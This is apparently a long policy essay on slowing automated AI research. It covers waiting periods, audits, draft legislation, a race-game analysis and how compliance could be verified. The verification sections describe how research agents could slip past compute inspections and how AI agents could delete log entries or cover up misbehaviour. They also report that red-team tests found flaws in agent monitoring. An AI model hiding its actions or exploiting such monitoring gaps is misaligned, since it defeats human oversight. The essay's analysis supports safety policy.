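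The length of the delay depends heavily on several assumptions. Lifland assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's law would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer might make many small improvements without ever triggering the wait. The delay would also shrink if researchers used the wait to prepare experiments for the new model to run on the day it ended, or if work done under the safety exemption also improved capabilities. It would grow if new models became much better at research than the ones before them, because researchers would lose more by using the old one.

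The growth model from the discussion of feedback supports Amodei's comparison with a control rod. Without a wait, software efficiency in the model became infinite after about fifteen years, given a returns ratio of 1.2 and all research done by AI. With a fixed wait it never becomes infinite, because the speed of research depends on models that were finished at least W days before. Provided that nothing gets around it, a wait therefore rules out the most extreme kind of runaway, though progress can still become very fast.

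### Compared with an extra year or two

A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year, so the 60-day wait alone would give much less delay than Amodei wants. The shortfall is probably larger, because the critical capabilities he has in mind would presumably arrive before superintelligence, after fewer waits. Scaling up Gould and Bostock's result in proportion gives a wait of at least 174 days for a one-year delay and at least 348 days for a two-year delay.

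The agency could use its discretion to impose waits that long. The AI Futures Project has also discussed letting AI systems assist with research only if they were trained at least nine months earlier. By the same scaling, a nine-month wait would gain at most about a year and a half. A wait that long could therefore produce roughly the delay Amodei seeks, but the 60 to 90 days he suggests as a starting point could not.

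Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop development, makes a calculation that is more favorable to the 14-day wait than the takeoff model is. He assumes six more generations of Claude before people lose control, and no progress during each wait. Anthropic would then gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. He writes that the inadequacy of this "very nearly makes me speechless". The true gain would be smaller, because researchers would keep working with the previous model.

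He also criticises Amodei for not adopting the longer wait unless competitors do the same. The formula partly supports this criticism. A 60-day wait that delays research by 12 days per model would use up a three-month lead only after seven or eight models, so Anthropic could probably try it alone for a while. If each model doubled the speed of research, however, the lead would be gone after three. A unilateral wait uses up little of the lead when it slows research only a little, but this also limits its effect. As models get better at research, the wait would have more effect and use up the lead faster.

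Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the waiting periods are too short, and said that nothing Amodei proposes "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today", according to Common Dreams. He is right that the waiting periods wouldn't, because they delay each acceleration but don't limit how fast progress can become. Amodei's full set of proposals might, though, because a government with the power to block training could use it to stop an acceleration if it were willing to.

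Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders answered Amodei by promoting their own bill. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar wrote. Sanders said a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. His argument holds only if the danger is as close as he thinks, which is the point in dispute. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small by building AI carefully. Lifland's group believes that many years of slowdown are needed, and that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible while it tries to negotiate an international agreement. On that view, a slowdown of a few months would be a useful start at best.

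### When the clock starts

Anthropic's wait starts "after training", but it is hard to say when training ends. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and they often keep training after the main run. A company could use a late checkpoint for research before declaring training finished. It could also split a large improvement into steps, none of them significant by itself.

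annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a version that closes both gaps. A developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the model. For a set number of days afterwards, staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. They could also go on training it, because a ban on further training would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing. It would also let better algorithms pile up for the next run.

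The rule would cover a whole family of models once any checkpoint in it was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. A series of small improvements would therefore trigger the rule once they added up to a substantial one.

| | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's experiment | annawang's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 |
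| Forbidden uses of the new model | Improving future frontier models | Research to make future models more capable | Everything inside the company except safety testing |
| What starts the wait | A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities | The end of training for a model that advances the frontier | Filing a checkpoint's hash with an auditor |
| Who can lengthen it | A qualified agency | Anthropic | The body that sets the rule |

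annawang's rule would forbid nearly all internal use, which removes the argument over which research counts as safety work. It would also protect outsiders from an untested agent that a company had put to work on ordinary software. However, alignment researchers couldn't use the best model for experiments on other models until the wait was over. The rule has one emergency exception, which would let an auditor release a named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as another model that was already causing damage.

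A ten-day waiting period may be too short to find the most important problems. annawang expects more capable models to have faults that take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together, when a task is very long or when a model has built up a memory. This is why the period can rise towards 90 days.

### Limits that depend on evidence

A waiting period can end without anyone having learned anything, so other proposals make progress depend on evidence. Amodei proposes that developers assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or deploying one internally. The assessment would cover alignment, monitoring and security, and the company would have to disclose serious incidents. Anthropic already assesses risks before more powerful training runs, and its Responsible Scaling Officer signs the assessment.

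An assessment before training can catch a problem while it is still easy to avoid. For example, if the company's security is too weak to protect the planned model, the company can improve it before training starts. But the assessors have to predict the abilities of a model that hasn't been trained. They can extrapolate from measurements of the previous model, but this is least reliable when progress is accelerating.

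thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the requirement but doubts that anybody could write one that a determined company would find hard to game. He says Anthropic itself has one safety document for California's disclosure law and another that it treats as the real policy. Independent audits of the reports would help, he thinks, if somebody settled who does the auditing and what happens when a report isn't good enough.

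The last of Amodei's five principles does specify a consequence. An agency could block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch at length. This extends the checkpoints he suggested in September, under which a developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing or deploying a model that had reached a threshold.

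Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that such a system can't work yet, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". A weak test can indeed be worse than none if it persuades people to stop worrying. Lifland and his colleagues prefer a cap on the compute that developers may use for AI research, which an inspector can check without understanding the models. Lifland still thinks the government should have the power to block models, because he trusts the companies' judgement even less.

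### Do the researchers still understand the research?

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test people instead of models. Each session is like the oral examination for a doctoral thesis, and if the team fails, work on the research in question stops.

The auditors choose a "contribution", a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs. It might be a new training recipe, an added dataset, or an experiment and its conclusions. It can include hundreds of agent runs, and the people who directed them and accepted the results are accountable for all of it, however much of the work AI did. For every key aspect, there must be someone on the team who knows it, but no single person has to know everything.

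The team needs to thoroughly understand the design, how the implementation behaves and the process that produced it, but needs only good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis behind them.

A team that fails an audit can appeal. If a unit fails repeatedly, the company also has to withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards until the failures stop. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to change behaviour before any auditor arrives. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

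A waiting period gives the team that built a new model time to understand it, but no reason to use that time. An audit gives the team a reason and takes as long as the team needs. A law could combine the two by requiring a wait of at least 60 days that ends only once the team has passed an audit.

Comprehension audits can require only a limited understanding of a model's inner workings, because nobody could pass a stricter test at present. A team could therefore explain every line of training code and still have produced a model with a hidden fault. The audits protect well against carelessness and meaningless approvals, but less well against a misaligned model whose code and experiments look normal.

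### Anthropic's draft bill

Six weeks before Amodei proposed the speed limit, Politico revealed a bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers in Washington. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, the bill would let the federal government block the release or continued operation of a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of at least $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

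Evaluators working under the Commerce Department would decide whether those conditions existed, and AI companies might pay their salaries. Only the department could then ask a federal court in Washington, DC, to halt the model.

A bill with these conditions would do almost nothing about automated research. Doubling the speed of AI research injures nobody in itself, and the harm it may bring closer is not imminent. Anthropic said the bill represents the framework it had advocated since June. That framework included automated research among the four dangers to test for, but Truthout does not list automated research among the dangers that are grounds for halting a model.

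The damage threshold is also high compared with the harm done in the incident that alarmed Amodei most, the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that the attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. Under the bill, the government could have acted only by persuading a judge that the same agents were about to do something far worse.

Tech Trenches reports that the draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two days after Politico's story, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise that part. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei now says a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

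Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the policy group LawAI, agrees with much of the November essay but doesn't believe that Anthropic will lobby for it. He notes that the only federal bill the company has supported contained none of the essay's sensible measures. Amodei has promised to make legislation on the five principles one of his top priorities as chief executive. To test this, Bullock proposes that somebody write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. The speed limit has no bill text or sponsor so far.

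### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI has called for compulsory public tracking of RSI. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun reporting voluntarily, but OpenAI counts the hours its agents run and Anthropic rates how much of its research Claude leads, so nobody can say which company has automated more. A legal duty to report would extend the practice to other developers and could make the figures comparable. An agency would need comparable figures to decide how long a waiting period should be.

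The figures could also cover how well people supervise the research. Bodkin and colleagues describe two measures that Chan and colleagues have proposed. In the first, a developer directs an AI system to sabotage experiments and checks whether the developer's normal oversight detects it. In the second, the developer examines how long each serious defect it has found went undetected, and how carefully people or machines had reviewed the work. The second measure reveals a decline in supervision only after the damage has begun, but the first can reveal it earlier.

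OpenAI's leaders went further on the day Amodei published his essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and they asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. Altman added on X that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". According to Tech Trenches, their essay gives no numerical threshold or timetable and names no body to enforce the commitment.

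Without those, it is hard to say what the promise would require. It leaves the company to decide whether it is about to lose control of its most valuable product, and a company is unlikely to conclude that while a rival is close behind. Amodei's 14 days are a much smaller concession, but an employee would know if Anthropic broke the rule.

### Objections from the industry

Critics in the technology industry mostly think that Amodei's law would do too much. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, summed up the plan as "Skynet with a press office," according to Freedom Bunker, whose article is openly hostile to the essay. He told his followers that the plan depends entirely on the regulator, and complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

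Le Pogam overstates this, since Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a "well-defined administrative process" that prevents arbitrary or secret judgements. His complaint is more justified for the waiting period, where the agency's discretion has no stated limit. Legislators could set a maximum and require the agency to publish its reasons for each extension. A low maximum would reassure people like Le Pogam, but it would prevent the long waits that could gain a year or more.

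Le Pogam and Tech Trenches both argue that the law would protect companies that are already ahead. It would apply only at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. But a company trying to reach the frontier would have to pay for testing and for hosting evaluators out of much smaller revenues than Anthropic's. This is a fair objection to the fixed costs, which a government could reduce by paying for the tests.

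Whether the wait itself favours the leaders depends on what a model's capabilities must be "significantly greater" than to trigger it. If the comparison is with the best model anywhere, a company that is only catching up never has to wait, and the rule holds back only the leader. If it is with the company's own previous model, everyone waits, and a challenger that improves in large jumps waits more days per model than a leader that improves in small ones. A legislator who wanted to avoid entrenching Anthropic and OpenAI would choose the first comparison, but a follower could then automate its research with a model as capable as the one the leader was still waiting to use.

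## What a state would give up by forgoing automated AI research

An American waiting period would bind Anthropic and OpenAI but not a developer in China. A government that limits automated research at home therefore has the same worry as a company that pauses alone, that its rivals will get ahead, and a government's rivals have armies and intelligence services. The country's agencies, banks and hospitals could still use the models they have, and its companies could still develop better ones with people doing more of the work, though the improvements would come later, possibly later than a rival's.

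### What a delay would cost

Governments talk most about the military loss. Goldstein describes how closely frontier models became tied to American security in the first half of 2026. In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, a model that could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks believed to be highly secure. In June, news reports said that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. The same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models.

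This kind of advantage is relative, since a model that finds security flaws in networks is worth most to a spy agency while its adversaries have nothing as good. A state that slows its research alone lets an adversary catch up and then find the flaws first, but if both slow down, each keeps roughly the position it had. Defence against criminals is a partial exception, because better protection for a hospital is useful whatever rival states do.

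Governments also expect AI to make their countries richer. Britain's technology secretary called it "the engine of economic power and of hard power" in *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (2026). Income from selling frontier models is still small compared with a national economy. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion, or roughly 0.2% of an American economy of about $30 trillion. A state would give up more in future growth, though nobody knows how much. If better models would add one percentage point to growth every year, and a limit delayed them by a year, output would be about 1% lower than without the limit for as long as the extra growth lasted.

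A country that stopped alone could avoid some of this loss by buying foreign models. It would then depend on the supplier's government, and the Commerce Department's order shows how suddenly a government can end access.

Scientific results cross borders more easily than models do. If researchers in China find a drug with the help of AI, American patients can eventually take it, so a state that slows down alone loses little of the scientific benefit. A limit on all states would delay the drug for everyone. The reverse is true of military power, where a state gives up much less under a joint limit than by slowing down alone.

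States also fear that whoever leads in AI will write the rules for it. Britain is a useful test of this fear because it has no independent company among the leaders (Google DeepMind is in London but belongs to an American firm) and has built expertise in testing instead. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story, puts the annual budget of the American counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute at about $10 million, an eighth of the British institute's. Britain now offers the institute's help to other countries and plans to publish draft international standards. This work at least gives Britain a voice in the debate over rules, but it is unclear whether Washington and Beijing will accept rules from a country with so little to give up.

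### How long could the United States hold back alone?

The United States has an advantage, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, who spoke at a panel quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Goldstein thinks the American lead rests mainly on better access to compute and could be short-lived, because China is determined to close that gap.

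Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. This bears only indirectly on the gap between the United States and China. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. The national gap could be wider if American companies use better models internally than they sell, or narrower if a Chinese company is keeping its best model to itself. A gap in general capability is also only a rough guide to a military one, which depends in part on how quickly armed forces put new models to use.

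Suppose Chinese AI companies are four months behind American ones at the present American pace, and AI already makes research 1.7 times as fast in both countries. If only the American companies gave up AI help, the Chinese ones would catch up in just under ten months, by the same arithmetic as for two companies. If AI made research only 1.3 times as fast, catching up would take more than 17 months, and if it made research three times as fast, six months. An eight-month gap would double all these times.

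Chips make the contest between countries less even than this. Suppose a chip shortage held Chinese developers using AI to 1.35 times the pace of American developers working without it. At an American uplift of 1.7, the Chinese developers would take more than 19 months to close the four-month gap. If the shortage held them to the unaided American pace, they would never close it. Chinese developers would also have less new American work to copy.

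American export controls on chips could therefore give the United States time for a one-sided limit, and Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety without loosening the controls. But this combination looks suspicious to China. A joint limit lengthens the leader's lead, as it does between companies. At an uplift of 1.7, a four-month lead would become almost seven months. China would be accepting a longer period in second place while the United States kept restricting its access to chips, and it might reasonably ask for something in return.

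### Conitzer's game

At an AI safety event in October 2026, Conitzer heard people describe the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Others there, including the researcher Geoffrey Irving, disputed this, and Conitzer worked out when the description holds.

Conitzer's game has two players, which can be companies or countries. Each either starts full RSI or abstains. A player that starts gains a private benefit of 1, and its RSI also does expected damage d to both players, with each possible harm weighted by its probability. (Conitzer writes r instead of d.) Because the benefit is 1, d is the ratio of damage to benefit, so at d = ½ the expected damage to each player is half the gain to the one that starts.

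In the first version, two RSI processes do twice as much harm as one. Country A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Damages add up | B goes ahead | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| A goes ahead | 1 − 2d, 1 − 2d | 1 − d, −d |
| A abstains | −d, 1 − d | 0, 0 |

If B goes ahead, A gets 1 − 2d by going ahead too and −d by abstaining. If B abstains, A gets 1 − d by going ahead and 0 by abstaining. In both cases, A gets 1 − d more by going ahead than by abstaining, so it should go ahead when d is below 1 and abstain when d is above 1. The same reasoning applies to B.

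Whether they regret the result depends on d:

- Below ½, both go ahead and both gain. At d = ¼ each gets ½, which beats the 0 from abstaining.
- Between ½ and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At d = ¾ each loses ½, though both could have had 0. Neither can escape by stopping alone, because the one that stops loses ¾.
- Above 1, going ahead is a mistake even for a selfish player. At d = 3/2, a country that goes ahead alone loses ½ itself and costs the other 3/2.

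In the second version, starting another process of recursive self-improvement (RSI) adds no risk once one is under way. This would be the case if RSI either always ends in catastrophe or never does, and nobody knows which.

| Damages do not add up | B goes ahead | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| A goes ahead | 1 − d, 1 − d | 1 − d, −d |
| A abstains | −d, 1 − d | 0, 0 |

If B goes ahead, A is now always better off by 1 if it joins in, because the damage happens anyway. If B abstains, A should go ahead only when d is below 1. So when d is below 1, both go ahead and both gain from it.

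When d is above 1, there are two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither player would gain by changing only its own choice. In one, both abstain and get 0. In the other, both go ahead, and at d = 3/2 each loses ½. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a duplex who both like candles. If the building is highly flammable, one lit candle burns down the whole house. A person living there alone would never take the risk, but a person whose neighbour lights candles every night gains nothing by not lighting their own. He suspects that people could end up in the bad equilibrium through habit, having lit smaller candles for years without harm.

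The truth is probably between the two versions. If a second process added half as much damage as the first, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma for d between ⅔ and 1. Both equilibria would exist for d between 1 and 2, and for d above 2 each side would do better to abstain whatever the other did.

In the second version, which has two equilibria, a state's best choice depends on how likely its rival is to abstain. Going ahead yields 1 − d whatever the rival does, while abstaining yields 0 if the rival also abstains and −d if it doesn't. Abstaining is therefore the better bet when the probability that the rival will abstain is greater than 1/d. At d = 1.1, a state would need to be about 91% confident that its rival will abstain. At d = 10, anything above 10% would be enough. The more harm a government expects from RSI relative to its benefit, the less assurance it needs before holding back.

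### What the model leaves out

Conitzer acknowledges several simplifications in his model. In it, both players suffer equal damage, and each makes a single decision about whether to press a button. Real automation comes in small steps, and many attempts at RSI would fail. He points out that governments could create a clearer decision point by agreeing on a red line.

The game also has only one round, whereas states choose repeatedly. A state that sees its rival break an agreement can resume its own research, so the rival would gain only the lead it built up before it was noticed. If cheating would be noticed, cooperation is therefore easier than in the tables.

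Another simplification matters more for states than for companies. Conitzer sets the benefit of the other player's RSI at 0 and says that a positive or negative number would make no difference to his argument. He is right about each player's own choice, but military advantage comes at the other side's expense, and this changes the value of a joint limit. Suppose 0.6 of the benefit is such advantage. If both countries go ahead, those parts cancel out, and in the first version each is left with 0.4 − 2d. Both would then be better off abstaining whenever d is above 0.2, instead of above 0.5. Both sides therefore gain more from a limit that binds them equally when more of RSI's value comes from beating the other side.

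The players also have no leads to defend, no allies, no companies lobbying them and no doubt about the value of d. Conitzer himself thinks nobody understands the risks of RSI well enough to say it is safe.

### Most of the quarrel is about d

In the first version, going ahead is worthwhile if and only if d is below 1. The benefit that d is measured against already includes the strategic value of being first. An official who says that the country would lose too much by holding back and an official who says that RSI isn't very dangerous are therefore making the same claim, that the damage is small compared with the benefit. Someone can agree with the first official about what the country would lose by falling behind and still want to stop, because they expect the damage to be greater.

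No government has published a value for d, but the limits a government would accept give some indication of its estimate. In the first version, a government that would refuse even a reliable joint limit must think d is below ½. One that would accept a joint limit but not stop alone must think d is between ½ and 1, and one that would stop alone must think d is above 1.

President Trump's public statements fit the lowest range of d. His government has made winning the race with China a national priority, and in September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as WSOC-TV reports. He may also doubt that a joint limit could be reliable, in which case he would refuse one even at a higher d. His statements alone are not enough to distinguish a low d from doubt about reliability.

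Amodei does not treat d as fixed, because he believes that careful building can make the risks very small. He opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which implies that much of the benefit is strategic. Yet he wants laws against full RSI, so he must think d is high for that form of automation at present. His position seems closest to the Prisoner's Dilemma, since he supports joint limits where possible but would have the United States delay alone only as long as its lead allows.

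The positions of the bans' sponsors imply a higher d. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would pause American development without waiting for China, which makes sense in the first version of the game only if d is above 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI state their view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which corresponds to the second version with an enormous d. If one process is enough to destroy everything, a country that abstains while its rival goes ahead saves nothing, so nearly all the value of abstaining comes from getting the rival to abstain too. This explains why MIRI drafted a treaty instead of a national law.

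### What Beijing has said

China has said so little about automated research that its position is hard to determine. The U.S. and Chinese governments agreed on a dialogue during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, and each published a text. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November. Both governments said the purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits, and both promised a channel for reporting incidents.

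The American name for the dialogue is misleading, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general and the dialogue isn't specifically about systems that surpass people. China's foreign ministry made a polite statement that commits Beijing to nothing. It said that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could "seek consensus in light of the latest situation", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

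On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China had begun their dialogue on AI. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The second aim is close to the problem of full recursive self-improvement (RSI), but exchanging good practice falls far short of accepting a limit.

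Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the incident channel could work, both governments would have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. A likely trigger for a report is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. A company that quietly automated its research would cause no such incident, so the development that worries Amodei might go unreported.

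McGuire thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. Goldstein is more pessimistic, and believes China's interest in safeguards is largely meant to reduce the American lead. Even if he is right, a limit might be possible, because a country that is behind and wants the leader to slow down has a reason to bargain. Agreeing on terms would be difficult, as China would want its own position to improve. Some Chinese scientists share the concern about self-improving AI and signed the Beijing red line in 2024, but they were not speaking for their government.

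### The British prime minister's warning

On 30 November, the day Amodei proposed his speed limit, Andy Burnham told a committee of the British Parliament that the world was approaching a tipping point. According to 10 Downing Street's official account, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he said that AI development might soon involve "little or no human at all", and that AI could then improve itself in ways people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling.

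Burnham based this on advice from his government's testers. The AI Security Institute (2026) had written to him the day before, and his office published the letter. In the passage he read to the committee, the institute says it believes, though it remains "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The institute also warns that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Critics accuse AI companies of promotion, but that charge does not apply in the same way to the institute, because it sells no AI.

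Burnham wants the G20 countries, which include the United States and China, to agree on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

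A strict version of the first would rule out full RSI, because people who have no part in making a model are in a poor position to intervene. The other three would let a company automate as fast as it liked, provided it reported what it was doing and let outsiders check its safeguards. Burnham hopes to have the agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, signed at the summit Britain will host in November 2027, but he admitted that the world can't wait that long to act. If Anthropic keeps up its recent pace, making in one year what used to be about two years' progress, the models available by then would be roughly two years ahead of today's at the older pace.

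He did not announce a limit on British developers in the meantime. That is consistent with either a Prisoner's Dilemma or the game with two equilibria. It also reflects that a British limit would restrain few of the companies that matter.

### Do states only give up what they don't want?

A common objection to any such agreement is that states have mostly renounced technologies that were of little use to them. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, when the United States already had a nuclear deterrent. Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had come to rely on them. Most of the world banned landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the treaty after Russia's invasion of Ukraine made mines look useful again. If value is what stops states from giving up technologies, automated AI research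 would be unusually hard to forgo, because it promises military power, wealth and scientific discovery together.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then ran a vast secret programme, so at least one signatory thought the weapons very valuable, even though it is easy to call a technology worthless after states have given it up. The case is discouraging, but it is more a lesson about cheating than about value.

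There are also clear cases of states limiting weapons they valued. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, including some of their newest. In 1972 they had agreed to restrict defences against ballistic missiles, though each would have liked to have such defences if the other did not. Both treaties collapsed, but each lasted about thirty years, longer than the 20-year ban on superintelligence proposed in *A Narrow Path*.

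These cases fit the version of the game that includes military advantage. Each side's missiles were valuable mainly because they threatened the other, so neither side lost much under a treaty that removed both sets. By the same reasoning, the military value of automated research does little to show that a joint limit is impossible, but it is a very good reason to expect cheating. Anthropic, quoted by Goldstein, warns that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead".

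The objection is stronger against the other half of the value. Only the manufacturer becomes poorer when a missile is destroyed, but a limit on AI research might delay cures and economic growth in every country that signed. Few arms control agreements have required states to give up something so useful in peacetime.

The nearest precedent is perhaps the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which most countries joined by promising never to build nuclear weapons while keeping the right to civil reactors. A similar treaty on AI would forbid full recursive self-improvement (RSI) but let states go on selling models, using them in hospitals and having agents assist human researchers. Keeping these civil benefits would make the treaty easier for states to sign. Ro Khanna's argument for acting early would also apply, since no state has full RSI yet. But nuclear inspectors can measure how far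 a country has enriched its uranium, and no comparable measurement distinguishes assisted research from fully automated research.

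## Whether compliance with a limit could be checked

To check a limit on automated research, an inspector would need to know which models a developer has, what work it gives them, and whether the results go into the next model. Satellite images show none of this. A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so it is hard to hide from anyone who knows where the chips are. Research agents are much harder to spot because they run as inference, on the same chips that serve customers. From outside, a server running an agent that debugs a bank's software looks the same as one running an agent that debugs a training job. Counting chips can therefore show that a company is able to break the limit, but not that it is doing so.

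### Chip registers and data-centre inspections

A chip register would record who owns each advanced AI chip and where it is. Few companies can make such chips, so governments could register new ones at the factory. Older chips are harder to trace. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding them through supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers.

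No international body keeps such a register today. Amodei supports a US bill on chip security, as thezvi notes. The original 2025 version would have required exported AI chips to be able to confirm their location. That would help against smuggling but would not cover chips that stay in the United States.

Once inspectors know how much computing power a site has, they have to tell training from inference. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the same model, while during inference, smaller groups of chips work separately and mostly send out text. Reinforcement learning blurs the difference, because the model spends much of its time producing attempts, which is inference. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to help with this, but these still need development. Until they are ready, inspectors would probably need continuing physical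 access.

Even a perfect meter would miss most automated research, because it would correctly record the agents' work as inference.

### The inspection scheme in MIRI's treaty

MIRI's draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, combines a chip register with advance notice of training. It would bar countries from allowing training runs above 10^24 operations, or further training of an existing model above 10^23. The limit on training runs is lower than the roughly 4 × 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, estimate it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

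Countries would have to report any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations to the ISIA, the treaty's inspectorate, before it started. They would hand over all the training code and an estimate of the computing needed, and give inspectors supervised access to the data. If the ISIA didn't respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead, but the ISIA could extend its review. It could also request copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 operations would need no approval.

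The chip rules are meant to stop anyone from avoiding these reports. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) into facilities that the ISIA could inspect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If a state suspected cheating elsewhere, a majority of the treaty's 15-member council could approve a challenge inspection. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, but only one vote each.

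At 40% of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and five years to reach 10^24. A small cluster outside the scheme could therefore train small models, but training a forbidden one would take too long to be useful.

The scheme is much weaker against research agents. It allows inference on existing models, and its definition of frontier methods excludes techniques such as prompting, which don't change a model's parameters. A state could therefore legally make its agents better at research by giving them better instructions. The unmonitored clusters might be large enough to run these agents, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits in the memory of 13 H100s, but they would have little room left for the agents' experiments.

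The treaty relies on Article VIII's limits on research to close this gap. Inspectors who read the code for a declared training run might notice an algorithm developed in breach of those limits. But a state could keep its new algorithms out of declared runs and use them only after leaving the treaty. Scher and colleagues believe their scheme would be technically sufficient today but acknowledge that advances in AI could make it less effective.

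### Records of computing and agent activity

Evidence from inside a company is much better. Developers keep accounts of which models use which chips, and OpenAI's figures on the chips that moved away from Astra show how precise these accounts can be. An inspector could use them to see whether a restricted model was still running, and could compare the totals with cloud companies' bills. But the accounts show what the work was for only through labels that the developer chose, and in most cases no outsider has a right to see them.

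Logs of agent activity can record which model acted, who gave it the task, which commands it ran and which code it changed. An inspector wouldn't have to read them all. If one job in a hundred broke the rule, a random sample of 300 jobs would have a 95% chance of including at least one breach. If one in a thousand did, the same chance would require a sample of about 3,000. The inspector must also be able to recognise a breach, which gets harder as work passes through more agents. Anthropic describes agents that now delegate hours of work to other agents, so the logs have to link each piece of work to the request that started it.

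The logs are plentiful, but an inspector can't yet rely on them being complete, because companies or the agents themselves could delete incriminating entries. Sending a regulator a hash of each day's logs would expose later changes, but not entries left out from the start. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents, and METR and Redwood Research later ran a similar test at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. METR also warned in October that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour, and it wants developers to treat the tools that observe these systems as critical to security.

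### METR at Anthropic

METR, an outside organisation, used such evidence when it assessed Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's report, the team's access included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for future models.

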